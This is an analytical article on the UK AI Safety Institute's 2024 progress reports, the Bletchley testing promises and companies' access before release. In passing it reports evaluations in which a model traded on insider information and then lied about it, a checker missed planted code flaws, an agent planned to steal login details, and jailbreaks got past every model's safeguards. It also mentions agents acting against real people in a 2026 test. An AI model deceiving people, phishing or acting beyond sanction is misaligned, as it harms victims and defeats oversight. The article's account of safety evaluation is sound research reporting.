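# The UK AI Safety Institute's third and fourth progress reports (2024) and the promises made at Bletchley

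## What was promised at Bletchley in November 2023

The UK AI Safety Institute (AISI) is a British government body that tests the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities and researches how to make them safer. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak launched it on 2 November 2023, the closing day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It began inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In 2026 Andy Burnham's new government broke up the department and moved the institute to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*.

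The institute's chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, wrote four public progress reports in its first year. Two date from autumn 2023, when the institute was still called the Frontier AI Taskforce, and two from February and May 2024. In the 2024 reports he claims delivery, so readers need to know what ministers and companies had promised to deliver. Those promises are harder to pin down than they should be, because the government described the same meeting in several different ways on the same day.

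### From taskforce to institute

The institute grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, which had a rather different purpose. Ministers announced the taskforce in April 2023, in the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*. Foundation models are systems, like the one behind ChatGPT, that developers train on huge amounts of data and that can then do many kinds of task. Ministers mentioned safety but mostly talked about national capability and wide adoption, and they planned to spend the money on model infrastructure and public service procurement. On 12 June, in *PM London Tech Week speech*, Sunak (2023) presented the same £100 million as more than any other government was spending on AI safety. Ministers repeated this claim in November, although they had first announced the money largely for other purposes.

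In that June speech Sunak also said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to give "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. Six days later the government named Hogarth as chair (*Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*). He had founded the start-up Songkick and the venture capital fund Plural, and had co-written the annual *State of AI* report since 2018. As an investor he had obvious potential conflicts of interest, and the terms he accepted included selling his personal holdings in companies that build foundation models or safety tools for them.

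On 7 September the government renamed the team the Frontier AI Taskforce. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. In his first progress report, published that day, Hogarth wrote that when he arrived in June the department employed one frontier AI researcher, who had three years of experience (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). Eleven weeks later the team had more than 50 years of experience between them. He used this total to measure what the state could do, and his second report, of 30 October, gave it as 150 years, with 11 partner organisations (Hogarth, 2023). The total is an odd measure of that, because it counts what people had done elsewhere and not anything they had yet tested in government. It does show that skilled people would leave well-paid jobs for the civil service, which was far from obvious at the time.

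The statements about access to models are less consistent. In September Hogarth wrote that the companies had "already committed to giving us deep model access". In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, given at the Royal Society on 26 October, Sunak (2023) said the companies had already trusted the UK with privileged access. On 30 October, in its second report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) wrote that it had been working with the companies since June "to secure" this access. Most likely, the companies made a real pledge in June and officials were still trying to turn it into usable access two days before the summit opened.

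### What evaluation means, and why the timing matters

An evaluation is a systematic test of what a model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are measures that a developer builds into a model or its service to stop harmful use. Models do not pass or fail an evaluation. When the AI Safety Institute (2024) explained its approach in February 2024, it described four techniques.

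The simplest test is a fixed set of questions. The institute's researchers compared language models on 101 questions in microbiology and found that accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. Tests like this are broad but shallow, and mostly help experts decide what to investigate further. In red-teaming, specialists do that by spending time with a model, probing its abilities and trying to break its safeguards. When the institute tried this with the company Faculty, users got past a model's safeguards immediately with basic prompting.

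In the third technique, human uplift studies, researchers measure how much more a person can do with the model than with existing tools such as web search. This is probably the most useful result for judging misuse, but it requires a careful experiment. The institute conceded that its early study of cyber-attacks, with the security firm Trail of Bits, relied on expert judgement and had no baseline of people working without a model. In the fourth technique, testers give the model tools and a goal and watch how far it gets by itself. The research group METR told one such AI agent to steal a student volunteer's login details. The agent made a plan, researched the student and drafted an email, but failed to finish setting up an account to send it from.

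Pre-deployment testing means doing this work before the developer releases the model to the public. After release, anyone can test the model through the public service. Before release, a tester needs the developer's permission, and the developer also controls how long the tester has and whether the safeguards are switched on. Without a law requiring access, a government has to ask for it. Early access matters because a tester who finds a serious danger after release is too late to prevent the first misuse. If the developer has published the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, nobody can withdraw them.

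### One meeting, several accounts

Sunak gave the boldest account of what the companies had agreed to. In his speech closing the summit, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) complained that until then only the companies developing new models had tested them for safety. He said that governments and companies had now reached a "landmark agreement" to test new models together before their release. He also welcomed the companies' agreement "to deepen the privileged access that the UK has to their models".

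The text behind that agreement is much softer. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement of the session's outcomes, lists the participants: ten countries, the European Union, and the companies Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. China signed the broader Bletchley Declaration on AI risk but is not on this list. The participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models. They "acknowledged" that developers have a responsibility to devise and conduct safety testing and that governments have an "increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken". Tests should take place before and after deployment, so that part of Sunak's account is accurate. But no company commits in the statement to giving its models to anyone, including the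 new British institute.

The governments also accepted this role only for models "developed within their countries", under their own laws. Of the ten companies on the list, only Google DeepMind has its headquarters in Britain, and its parent is American. Read literally, the statement therefore gives the US government the leading role in testing most of these models. The participants added that the clause did not reduce a government's duty to protect its citizens where a model is deployed. Governments also planned to share test results with those countries when they could do so safely, but this falls well short of privileged access to the models.

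The most guarded version is in the institute's founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, presented to Parliament. The paper said that the institute's research and evaluations would "depend on access to frontier AI systems". It noted that companies had pledged priority access to the Taskforce in June, and added that "We will seek that these companies will also provide access for the Institute". The phrase "will seek" suggests that officials did not think the pledge passed automatically to the institute as the Taskforce's successor. The government kept the sentence when it updated the paper on 17 January 2024.

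Other official texts give accounts similar to Sunak's, so his version can't be put down to a politician's enthusiasm alone. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), also of 2 November, said that countries and companies had "agreed to state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release. It also said that the UK "welcomed commitments from companies in attendance" to work with the institute so that it could test their frontier models before deployment. This is much more specific than the statement on testing, and it names the institute. A week later, the department gave Parliament the same account, almost word for word, in UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

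The record of that week doesn't contain the same commitment in the companies' own words. The UK government's launch announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, quotes company leaders praising the institute. Dario Amodei of Anthropic looked forward to "partnering closely", Sam Altman of OpenAI to working with the institute, and Nick Clegg of Meta to helping develop benchmarks. None of them mentioned giving the institute a model before release. This doesn't prove that they had refused, since people rarely put terms of access into a congratulatory quote. But the strongest evidence from that week of a company promise is the British government's report that it had received one.

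Reporters noticed the gap immediately. UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023) reported that it was unclear whether the agreement was voluntary or binding, which later became a separate dispute. Hogarth's later descriptions of the agreement also varied. In February, he wrote in *AI Safety Institute: third progress report* (2024) that nine companies had "agreed to work with governments to test their next generation models". He presumably counted Google and Google DeepMind as one. In May, he wrote in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) that they had agreed "to collaborate on safety evaluations", which is closer to the original statement.

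### Functions, money and limits

The documents agree much more closely about the institute itself. In the founding paper, the UK government gave it three functions. First, the institute would develop and run evaluations, initially in four areas: capabilities that could help people do harm, such as in cybercrime or biology; effects on society, such as bias and manipulation; the strength of safeguards; and the risk that humans lose control of a system. Second, it would carry out foundational safety research, including work on better evaluations and on safety methods that companies were neglecting. Third, it would set up voluntary channels for governments, companies, researchers and the public to exchange information. The government saw a practical role for a state body in this third function, because competition law and concerns about intellectual property can stop rival firms from sharing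 what they know.

Ministers promised to keep funding the institute at the Taskforce's 2024–25 level each year for the rest of the decade, provided it could show that it still needed that much. They gave no yearly figure, but the AI Security Institute has since put its budget at £66 million a year. They also promised the institute priority use of the AI Research Resource, a set of publicly funded supercomputers. Few public bodies own the computing power needed for research on large models.

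The same drafters said that the institute was not a regulator, would not certify any system as "safe", and would take no responsibility for decisions to release one. They warned that evaluations might miss the full extent of a model's abilities or fail to show that its safeguards work. In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute added that it could not test every released model and called itself a "secondary check". However well it tested models, it had no power to stop a launch. It also could not demand a model for testing, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, note that it still has no legal power to do so.

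### The promises

Put together, the documents contain six undertakings that one can check against later events. They vary a lot in how firm they are.

1. An evaluation process ready for the models of 2024. The statement on testing makes this the institute's first milestone: a process "in time to assess the next generation of models", including those due out the following year. Sunak's version was stricter, since he wanted the institute to assess them before their release.

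2. Access before release. The wording runs from "will seek" in the founding paper to "commitments from companies" in the chair's summary. No document names a particular model or a minimum period for testing, and none describes how deep the access should go.

3. Foundational research. The institute was to launch exploratory projects and bring in outside researchers. Ministers set no quantity and no date, which makes this an easy promise to keep.

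4. Information sharing. The institute was to share its findings "appropriately" with policymakers, regulators, companies, other countries and the public. Ministers did not promise to publish every result.

5. An international scientific review. The countries at the summit backed a "State of the Science" report on the abilities and risks of advanced AI, with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as chair and the institute as secretariat. The authors were to summarise existing research and make no policy recommendations. It later became the International Scientific Report, whose findings belong with the institute's work of 2024.

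6. Partnerships with other governments. The UK announced two on launch day, with the US AI Safety Institute and with Singapore. It also undertook to help other countries build their own capacity for testing, and the governments planned to work towards shared methods and, "in due course", shared standards.

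## What the February and May 2024 reports say was done

Hogarth published his third report on 5 February 2024, three months after Bletchley, and his fourth on 20 May, the day before a second summit opened in Seoul. In February he wrote mostly about who had joined and what they planned to test. By May he was writing about "products", and he had three of them: results from the institute's tests, software for running such tests, and an international review of the science. That is a lot for a team that had barely existed a year earlier. Side by side, the main announcements were:

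| Subject | February 2024 | May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical researchers | 23, with a target of 50–60 by the end of the year | More than 30 |
| Combined frontier AI experience | 168 years, up from 150 | No figure |
| Senior appointments | Geoffrey Irving and Chris Summerfield | Jade Leung as Chief Technology Officer |
| Testing | Four areas of work | Results from April tests of public models |
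| Foundational research | News "in the coming months" | No news |
| Scientific review | Principles, and a first meeting of the advisory panel | Interim report |
| Partnerships | Over 20 outside organisations | Agreements with the US and Canada, plans for a San Francisco office and an international network |

### Hiring

*Third progress report* (Hogarth, 2024) gives a target of 50 to 60 technical researchers. The AI Security Institute's May figure suggests the team was then growing by about two researchers a month, but it needed closer to three a month to reach even 50 by December.

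Who the institute hired mattered at least as much as how many people it hired. Geoffrey Irving had led safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and was best known for "debate", a proposal for supervising AI systems that are more capable than people. Hogarth recalled a potential recruit telling him in July 2023 that he might never get someone like Irving. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving writes that he joined in December 2023 but officially started only in April 2024, after the February announcement. Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, came to lead the work on AI's effects on society. Jade Leung had joined from OpenAI in October 2023.

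Hogarth also reported two departures in February. David Krueger, an academic who had helped set up the institute, was returning to research and advocacy after six months. Rumman Chowdhury, whom Hogarth had announced as a research director in October, would now collaborate in "other ways", partly so that she could continue her other projects. He put this news in a paragraph about consolidating and strengthening the team, which is an overly favourable description of losing a research director so soon after announcing her.

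In the same paragraph he called cumulative years of frontier AI experience the institute's "core KPI", or main performance indicator. The total had risen from 150 to 168 between November and January. In May he gave no figure and didn't explain why. Perhaps he no longer needed one, since he could now point to test results. He instead listed an external advisory board, whose members included Yoshua Bengio and Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ.

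Hogarth did not explain what "the difficulties and bureaucracy we've overcome" were, but one was the civil service's hiring process. According to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), candidates in this field expect to go from application to starting work in about a week. The law normally requires fair and open competition for civil service jobs, but it lets the Commission make exceptions. In 2024 the Commission began a pilot that let the institute hire a few specialists without open competition, with limits on the type of role and how it interviewed them. The Commission later expanded the pilot and offered the same arrangement to other public bodies.

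It is unclear whether the institute met its hiring target on time. In November 2024, six weeks before the deadline, its director and chief technology officer reviewed the year (Ilott and Leung, *Our First Year*) but gave no headcount. The institute eventually passed the target by a wide margin. In a June 2026 advert for a new director, AISI reported over 100 technical staff and about 200 people in all.

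It has been less successful at keeping its first research leaders. Irving, who became chief scientist, announced in 2026 that he was leaving for family reasons and would start a nonprofit. AISI's *Careers* page now lists him and Yarin Gal, the third research director of 2024, as former staff. Leung gave up her full-time post in September 2026 and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). AISI's *About* page still lists Summerfield as a research director.

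### The April 2024 tests

In February, Hogarth kept the founding paper's four areas of testing, labelling them misuse, societal impacts, autonomous systems and safeguards. He also said that the AI Safety Institute had begun testing models before their release, a claim that needs separate examination. Four days later, the institute explained that it chose models by estimating how likely each one was to have harmful abilities, based on rough proxies such as the computing power used to train it and how widely available it would be.

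In the same paper, the institute described several demonstrations from Bletchley. In one, the research group Apollo Research had a language model manage a fictional company's share portfolio. Apollo told the model that insider trading was illegal, pressured it to perform, and then gave it an insider tip. The model traded on the tip 70% of the time and often lied about it afterwards. In another, Redwood Research had a weaker model check a stronger model's code for deliberately planted flaws, and the checker missed them about half the time. The institute said these demonstrations were meant to show a broad audience the state of the field and were not robust evaluations.

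Government Technology's *UK AI Safety Institute to expand to San Francisco* quotes Hogarth as saying that the May results were the first time the institute could share some details of its evaluation work with the public. In its technical post, AISI (2024) reported on five publicly available language models, which it called Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow instead of using their real names.

**Cyber.** The models attempted 83 "capture the flag" challenges for high-school students and 12 for university students. These involve finding a hidden piece of text by, for example, writing a script or querying a server. The models might have seen these public challenges in training, so experts also wrote 10 private ones. Each model had three attempts at every challenge and could use software tools. The best models solved more than half of the high-school set, but on the university set they managed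 little beyond some reverse engineering of files. They did about as well on the private challenges, which suggests they weren't simply remembering answers.

**Chemistry and biology.** The institute asked the models more than 600 private questions and compared their written answers with those of human experts, who could search the web and spend up to an hour on each question. Most models did about as well as the experts. Green was slightly weaker, and Yellow gave more incomplete answers.

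This result is impressive but has weaknesses. In three of the four groups of questions, the human baseline came from only two or three experts. The institute also used another AI model to mark the answers. This model almost never accepted an answer that people had judged wrong, but it was less reliable on partly correct ones. Its agreement with human markers was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.8 between the humans. More importantly, answering questions about biology is very different from helping someone carry out an attack. The institute knew this and said it was running human uplift studies to measure the real risk more closely.

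**Agents.** Researchers gave three models tools for running code and editing files, then set them software tasks grouped by how long a skilled engineer would need. Purple and Blue completed 20–40% of the tasks that take a person under an hour, such as fixing a fault on a Linux machine. Neither completed any of the long tasks, which could take a person up to 20 hours. Green completed fewer than 10% of the short tasks and didn't attempt the long ones. On the long tasks, the models usually started with a sensible plan but didn't test their work enough or failed to correct early mistakes.

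In the May report, Hogarth said the institute's own agents were "firmly in the top 3" on GAIA, a public benchmark for AI assistants. According to the technical post, the institute scored 25%, the leader 32% and the next team below the institute 24%. He was right about the ranking, but "firmly" is a stretch for a one-point lead.

**Safeguards.** Researchers asked four models harmful questions, first directly and then using simple attacks to get round the safeguards. Most models usually refused when asked directly, though Green complied with up to 28% of the institute's private questions. Under attack, all four complied with almost every question at least once in five attempts. The attacks didn't noticeably reduce the models' accuracy on related harmless questions, so the harmful answers may well have been accurate too.

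The institute sent each developer the detailed findings on its own model. By November 2024 it had evaluated 16 models, according to Ilott and Leung.

Most of the April results went out of date quickly. In 2023 the best models could handle cyber tasks suited to someone with less than a year's experience. By 2025 they had begun to complete tasks that usually need ten years or more, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. Success on hour-long software tasks rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40%. In 2024 AISI first tested a model that beat PhD holders on its biology questions, and later models have far surpassed them. The finding on safeguards has held up better. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes large improvements in safeguards, but AISI's testers could still get past those of every system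 in some way.

Hogarth ended the May report by discussing what might come next, under the heading "Maybe agents". He thought agents might let malicious people do things in the real world that they couldn't do before. In 2026 the AI Security Institute had to disclose that AI agents in one of its own routine cyber tests had taken sustained and unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Hogarth was right to focus on agents, though in this case the trouble came from the agents themselves.

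### What had gone quiet by May

Societal impacts was one of the four areas in February and had a newly hired research director, but the April exercise didn't cover it. The institute said only that it was researching how advanced AI directly affects users. Part of the reason is that an automated test can show whether a model solves a puzzle but not whether months of conversation change what a person believes.

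The institute had done some early work in this area. For its February paper, researchers asked a language model to recommend careers to invented teenagers. When a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model suggested becoming a diplomat 93% of the time. With less affluent parents, this fell to 13%, and the model suggested becoming a historian 74% of the time. The institute said then that it was expanding its societal work.

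A year later, a new government described the institute's work differently. When the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the institute, he told Parliament that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on", and that its work didn't centre on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination" (UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)). Kyle was partly right, because bias was never the institute's main subject, but "always" is hard to reconcile with the February 2024 paper. Other parts of the societal work survived. The institute still studies how AI can influence people's views, and has since published a large study of AI persuasion in the journal *Science*. It also still works on societal resilience, the subject of a programme that Hogarth previewed in May 2024.

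In the February paper, the institute promised foundational research on explaining how models reach their outputs, changing their behaviour, finding new approaches to alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), and drawing out hidden abilities and breaking safeguards. Foundational research was also absent from the products Hogarth presented in May, and he didn't mention the promise. Only three months had passed, though, and Irving had been in post for only weeks.

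The research came more slowly than "the coming months" suggests. By November 2024 the institute had called for outside collaborators, offered a bounty for new evaluations, and begun funding research on systemic risks. It published a full research agenda in May 2025, according to techUK's *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025). By June 2026 its Alignment Project had awarded over £27 million to more than 60 teams.

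Irving's account helps explain the slow start. He writes that he joined mainly to advise on policy, because he thought most of the technical safety work he cared about was better done inside AI companies. He now calls this "a bad take". Soon after he arrived, the institute set up a team to work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and later split it into several teams. One line of work was AI control, the study of how to limit the harm a model can do even if it is working against its users. When the institute began this research, no developer had such measures in place, so its researchers had to simulate the defences before attacking them. Irving says OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced monitoring of this kind.

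### Inspect and the scientific report

The institute used a software library called Inspect to build and run its April tests. Most evaluations involve the same steps: giving a model questions or tasks, providing tools where it needs them, and grading its output. With a shared library, testers don't have to rebuild the code for these steps for each model, and they can run each other's tests. The institute released Inspect in May 2024 under an open-source licence, so anyone could use it for free. Hogarth argued that this could help companies, universities and governments coordinate.

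This has probably been the most successful of the May announcements. Outsiders could run the software whether or not they trusted the institute's conclusions. By November 2024 other governments and some leading AI developers were using it, according to Ilott and Leung, and the institute was adding dozens of ready-made evaluations. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) also found it popular with businesses and governments, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that non-profits around the world have adopted the institute's tools.

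The International Scientific Report moved quickly too. In February Hogarth could report only its principles and a first meeting of its advisory panel, with representatives of 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations. The interim version, published in May, reviews the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, assesses technical methods for reducing those risks, and sets out where scientists disagree. It was modelled on the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Hogarth's opening summary calls it the "first" report, and he makes clear only further down that it was an interim one.

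The full version followed as the 2025 International AI Safety Report. Kyle cited it in his February 2025 statement as a warning that risks may come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. He kept this older concern about control even though he was then renaming the institute to stress security against criminals and hostile states.

### Partners at home and abroad

Between October and February the institute doubled its outside partners to more than 20. The partners, who included Pattern Labs, FutureHouse and Fuzzy Labs, mostly built tests. With 23 researchers, the institute could hardly have covered biology, chemistry, cyber-attacks and autonomous agents without them.

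By May, Hogarth was writing mostly about other governments. In April 2024 Michelle Donelan and the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, signed a memorandum of understanding under which their countries' institutes would make their work on testing, standards and research compatible. This led the two institutes to jointly evaluate an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024 (US AISI and UK AISI (2024)). Each ran its own tests, and together the tests covered biology, cyber, software and AI development, and safeguards. By January 2025, however, TIME was reporting that Donald Trump's election had left the American institute's future uncertain.

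There is less public evidence of what came of the agreement with Canada, which ministers announced on 20 May. The two sides planned to share expertise and let staff move between their institutes. In their review that November, Ilott and Leung described several joint tests with the United States but didn't mention Canada.

The wider network that Hogarth wanted formed faster. Governments agreed at the Seoul summit that same week to launch it, according to the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit 2024* page, and by November it had ten members ready for a first meeting. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that the British often helped other countries set up their institutes. The network was still meeting in 2026, under the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Like the British institute, it no longer has "safety" in its name. The AI Security Institute has also continued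 to make agreements with individual countries, including a joint statement with Germany in June 2026.

The plan for a San Francisco office was most likely dropped. Hogarth hoped the office would bring the institute closer to its American counterpart and help it recruit in Silicon Valley. It was due to open in the summer of 2024, but Labour won the general election that July and began looking for savings. In August Coulter reported for Reuters, citing a single unnamed source, that the new government was considering scrapping the office, where staff would have earned market rates of over $100,000. In late November 2026 the institute's careers page listed offices in London and six other British cities, but none abroad.

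## Whether companies promised and gave access before release

In February 2024 Hogarth wrote that the institute had begun testing "models from leading AI companies" before their release. In the fourth report, in May, he cited a single test, of "a frontier model before it was deployed", which the Chancellor had already announced in the Budget. He didn't name the model or its developer. He also reported "real engagement" from the leading companies and said he would share more in due course.

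These claims are compatible, since he never wrote that there had been only one such test. But he was listing the institute's achievements, so he would probably have mentioned a second frontier model if there had been one. Politico reported in April, between the two reports, that most of the leading companies weren't giving the institute early access. Whether those companies broke a promise depends on what "access" meant and who had promised it.

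### What "access" meant

TIME traces the promise to a meeting in Downing Street in May 2023, where Sunak got Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei to agree that his officials could test their latest models before release. Three weeks later he announced this as "early or priority access". The government had negotiated that phrase with the companies, but nobody had settled the technical details. Because of the "or", a company could also keep to those words by giving the government priority access to a model that was already public.

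A small team in Downing Street then had to work out what to ask for. Officials could request the model weights, which would let them study a model directly. They could try to run models on secure government computers and test them on classified subjects such as nuclear weapons. Or they could accept remote access to a model on the company's own computers, where company staff might watch the tests.

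Officials asked for the models' weights, and relations with the companies became strained. The companies saw the weights as their most valuable intellectual property and had spent millions on protecting them from theft. If they gave the weights to one government, others would ask too, including some undemocratic ones. Officials soon realised that they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface. They dropped the request and privately admitted that it had been a mistake. They also decided that staying on good terms with the companies mattered more than pushing them, because the testing depended on the companies' cooperation.

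Some researchers worried that a company that could see the institute's tests might adjust its model to hide unsafe behaviour. As a compromise, the companies agreed to keep no logs of the tests and not to make individual testers identify themselves, and the institute agreed that its testers would not type classified information into the models. A tester could, for example, ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one. Irving argued that a model that can design advanced experiments for the harmless virus can do the same for the dangerous one. This seems right for general laboratory skill, but asking about a harmless virus works less well for finding out whether a model knows a specific fact about the dangerous one.

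The institute got useful access, but it was much shallower than the "deep model access" that Hogarth had described in September 2023. *Safety first?* (2024), by researchers at Britain's independent Ada Lovelace Institute, reported that testers usually just sent prompts to a model through an API, a connection between computer programs. The testers couldn't examine the training data, which made it hard to judge whether a model might have dangerous abilities that nobody had thought to test. Two years later, the institute's researchers still received no information about how companies trained their top models, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Irving told TIME that, with the access the institute had, some experiments were possible only inside the companies. He didn't rule out asking for weights again, "more intensely", if the institute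 needed them.

### The companies' reasons in April 2024

Companies were the first to complain. Days after Hogarth's February report, *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'* (Gale, 2024) relayed a Financial Times story in which people close to the companies asked how long the tests would take and what would happen if the institute found a fault. They pointed out that no law required a company to change or delay a product because of the results. A government spokesperson replied that access before deployment was "one of the key agreements companies signed up to" at Bletchley, and that ministers would expect companies to deal with any risks before launch.

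The Politico story in April was more damaging. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, wrote in its newsletter that, according to the story, only Google DeepMind had shared models with the institute before deployment, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had failed to do so. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful language model available to the public, without giving the institute any time to test it. The institute existed to examine such models and was almost certainly ready, since Hogarth had announced in February that testing was under way. The Center concluded that companies could not be trusted to keep safety commitments that conflicted with their business interests, and that competition put even companies worried about safety under pressure to cut corners.

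The companies gave several reasons, and some fit the November 2023 texts better than others.

Meta's spokesperson argued that it was an American company and should only have to comply with American regulations. Critics gave this argument too little credit, because in the UK government's statement on testing, governments had accepted a role only for models developed in their own countries, though they kept their duty to protect their own citizens. But the American institute didn't sign access agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic until August 2024, according to TIME, and Meta wasn't part of them. Leaving testing to that institute in April would probably have meant that no government tested these models before release.

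Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". The participants at Bletchley had also described evaluation as "a complex technical challenge", and the negotiations over logs and classified material suggest that it was difficult. Yet Google DeepMind had managed pre-deployment testing by then, and Anthropic managed it later the same year. The difficulty explains a delay of some months but doesn't justify releasing models without testing them.

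Other people at the companies worried about leaks of trade secrets. This was a good argument against handing over weights, but the government had stopped asking for them. A tester who sends prompts through an API learns what a model can do but very little about how the company built it. A company might still fear that news of an unreleased product would get out, but that is a smaller problem, and confidentiality terms can mostly deal with it.

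The last worry was that tests would delay releases. Nothing agreed at Bletchley gave a government the power to hold up a launch, so a company could release its model on schedule even if the institute hadn't finished testing. The main drawback for companies was that the institute might find a serious problem just before launch, and the company would then have to choose between fixing it and ignoring a government's warning. Companies would understandably dislike this, but finding such problems is the main reason for testing before release.

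### Whether there was a promise to break

All of this assumes that the companies had promised something, which one commenter on the Center for AI Safety's newsletter doubted. The commenter suggested that Politico had invented the commitment or that people had repeated it inaccurately. On this view, there was only the session on testing, which produced no specific commitments.

The texts mostly support the sceptics. The companies at that session "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests, and the AI Safety Institute went back to this weaker wording in its technical paper, four days after Hogarth wrote that companies "agreed". The spokesperson's phrase "signed up to" suggests a signed document, but nobody has published one. Even the UK government's triumphant press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023), described only an agreement that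 governments had a role in seeing that external testing took place.

The argument that the companies did promise access rests on what everyone seems to have understood at the time. At a summit the companies were attending, Sunak announced a "landmark agreement" to test models before release. The Independent reported that the institute would test new models before launch as part of a new deal. The law firm Pinsent Masons told its clients in *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit* that the companies had "agreed to the arrangements" for government tests. In the government's press release, Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, talked about "voluntary commitments" and warned that they wouldn't mean much without more accountability. When Politico confronted the companies, they explained why testing was hard or why it was someone else's job. In the replies the Center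 quoted, no company denied that there had been an agreement.

The Center for AI Safety gave this silence a lot of weight in its reply to the sceptic. It thought there had probably been a verbal or handshake agreement, and that the companies had violated the spirit of that agreement but no specific written commitment. It then accepted that the sceptic might be right and the companies might have violated nothing, and it rewrote the opening of its newsletter to set out the evidence more carefully.

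The companies' silence is weaker evidence than it seems, because a company negotiating with a government has good reason not to contradict the prime minister in public. But they also let a flattering belief stand for months when they could have quietly corrected it.

The pledge of June 2023 is a better candidate for the source of the promise than Bletchley, because Sunak named three companies and said they had "committed". Much of the confusion comes from tracing the promise to Bletchley instead. If TIME's account of the Downing Street meeting is right, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had personally agreed to give access before release, and Anthropic's launch of Claude 3 clearly breached what Amodei had told Sunak. Meta was not one of the three, so the case against it rests only on the vaguer agreement in November. Even careful observers disagreed about who had promised what. The Ada Lovelace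 Institute listed Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic as having committed before the summit, while Gale said Google, DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed commitments there. Such disagreement would be expected if the government had never written down and published the terms.

### The models tested in 2024 and 2025

In January 2025 TIME identified Google's Gemini Ultra as one of the models the institute had tested before release, citing three people with knowledge of the matter. Two of them said the test had found no significant risks that weren't already known. Google released Gemini Ultra in February 2024, so it is very likely the unnamed frontier model in Hogarth's May report. This confirms his claim in February that testing had started, and fits Politico's report that Google DeepMind was cooperating. There is still no public evidence that testing by then covered more than one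 company's models, as his phrase "models from leading AI companies" implied.

His claim of "real engagement" has proved more accurate. OpenAI and Anthropic stated in their launch documents that the institute had tested o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, respectively, before release. So two of the three companies that Politico had criticised in April gave early access before the end of the year. The critics were right about the situation in April, but it was too soon to conclude that the arrangement had failed. Meta is the exception, since none of the three models that TIME names is Meta's.

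The larger totals don't show how many models the institute tested before release. The 16 models that Ilott and Leung counted in the first year included some that were already public, and TIME could establish only that "at least three" of the tests came before a launch. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament in October 2025, the junior technology minister Narayan (2025) put the total at over 30, tested "both pre and post deployment", but didn't say how many were in each group. In May 2024, Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reported that the institute declined to say which companies' models it had tested. Outsiders have therefore had to rely on the developers and on leaks to find out what the institute saw before release.

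Access before release became a problem in 2025 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released on 25 March. Two weeks later, Fortune (2025) reported that a Google spokesperson hadn't answered when asked whether the British or American institute had evaluated the model, although Google had given the British institute earlier Gemini models. At the end of August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its international pledges. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) quotes a spokesperson's reply that the company's models undergo rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI", and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception". The reply was accurate but didn't mention what the company told TIME, that it had shared the model with the institute only after releasing it.

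The parliamentarians were relying on a newer pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Google and 15 other companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Unlike the Bletchley statement, this pledge had published terms. The companies promised to report publicly on their models' abilities and risks, and to explain whether and how outsiders such as government institutes had taken part in testing. Google published its first short safety document 22 days after the release. On 28 April it added details and mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them, which is hard to reconcile with the promise to explain outsiders' part in testing. That promise did not require companies to give governments access before release, so the late access did not break it.

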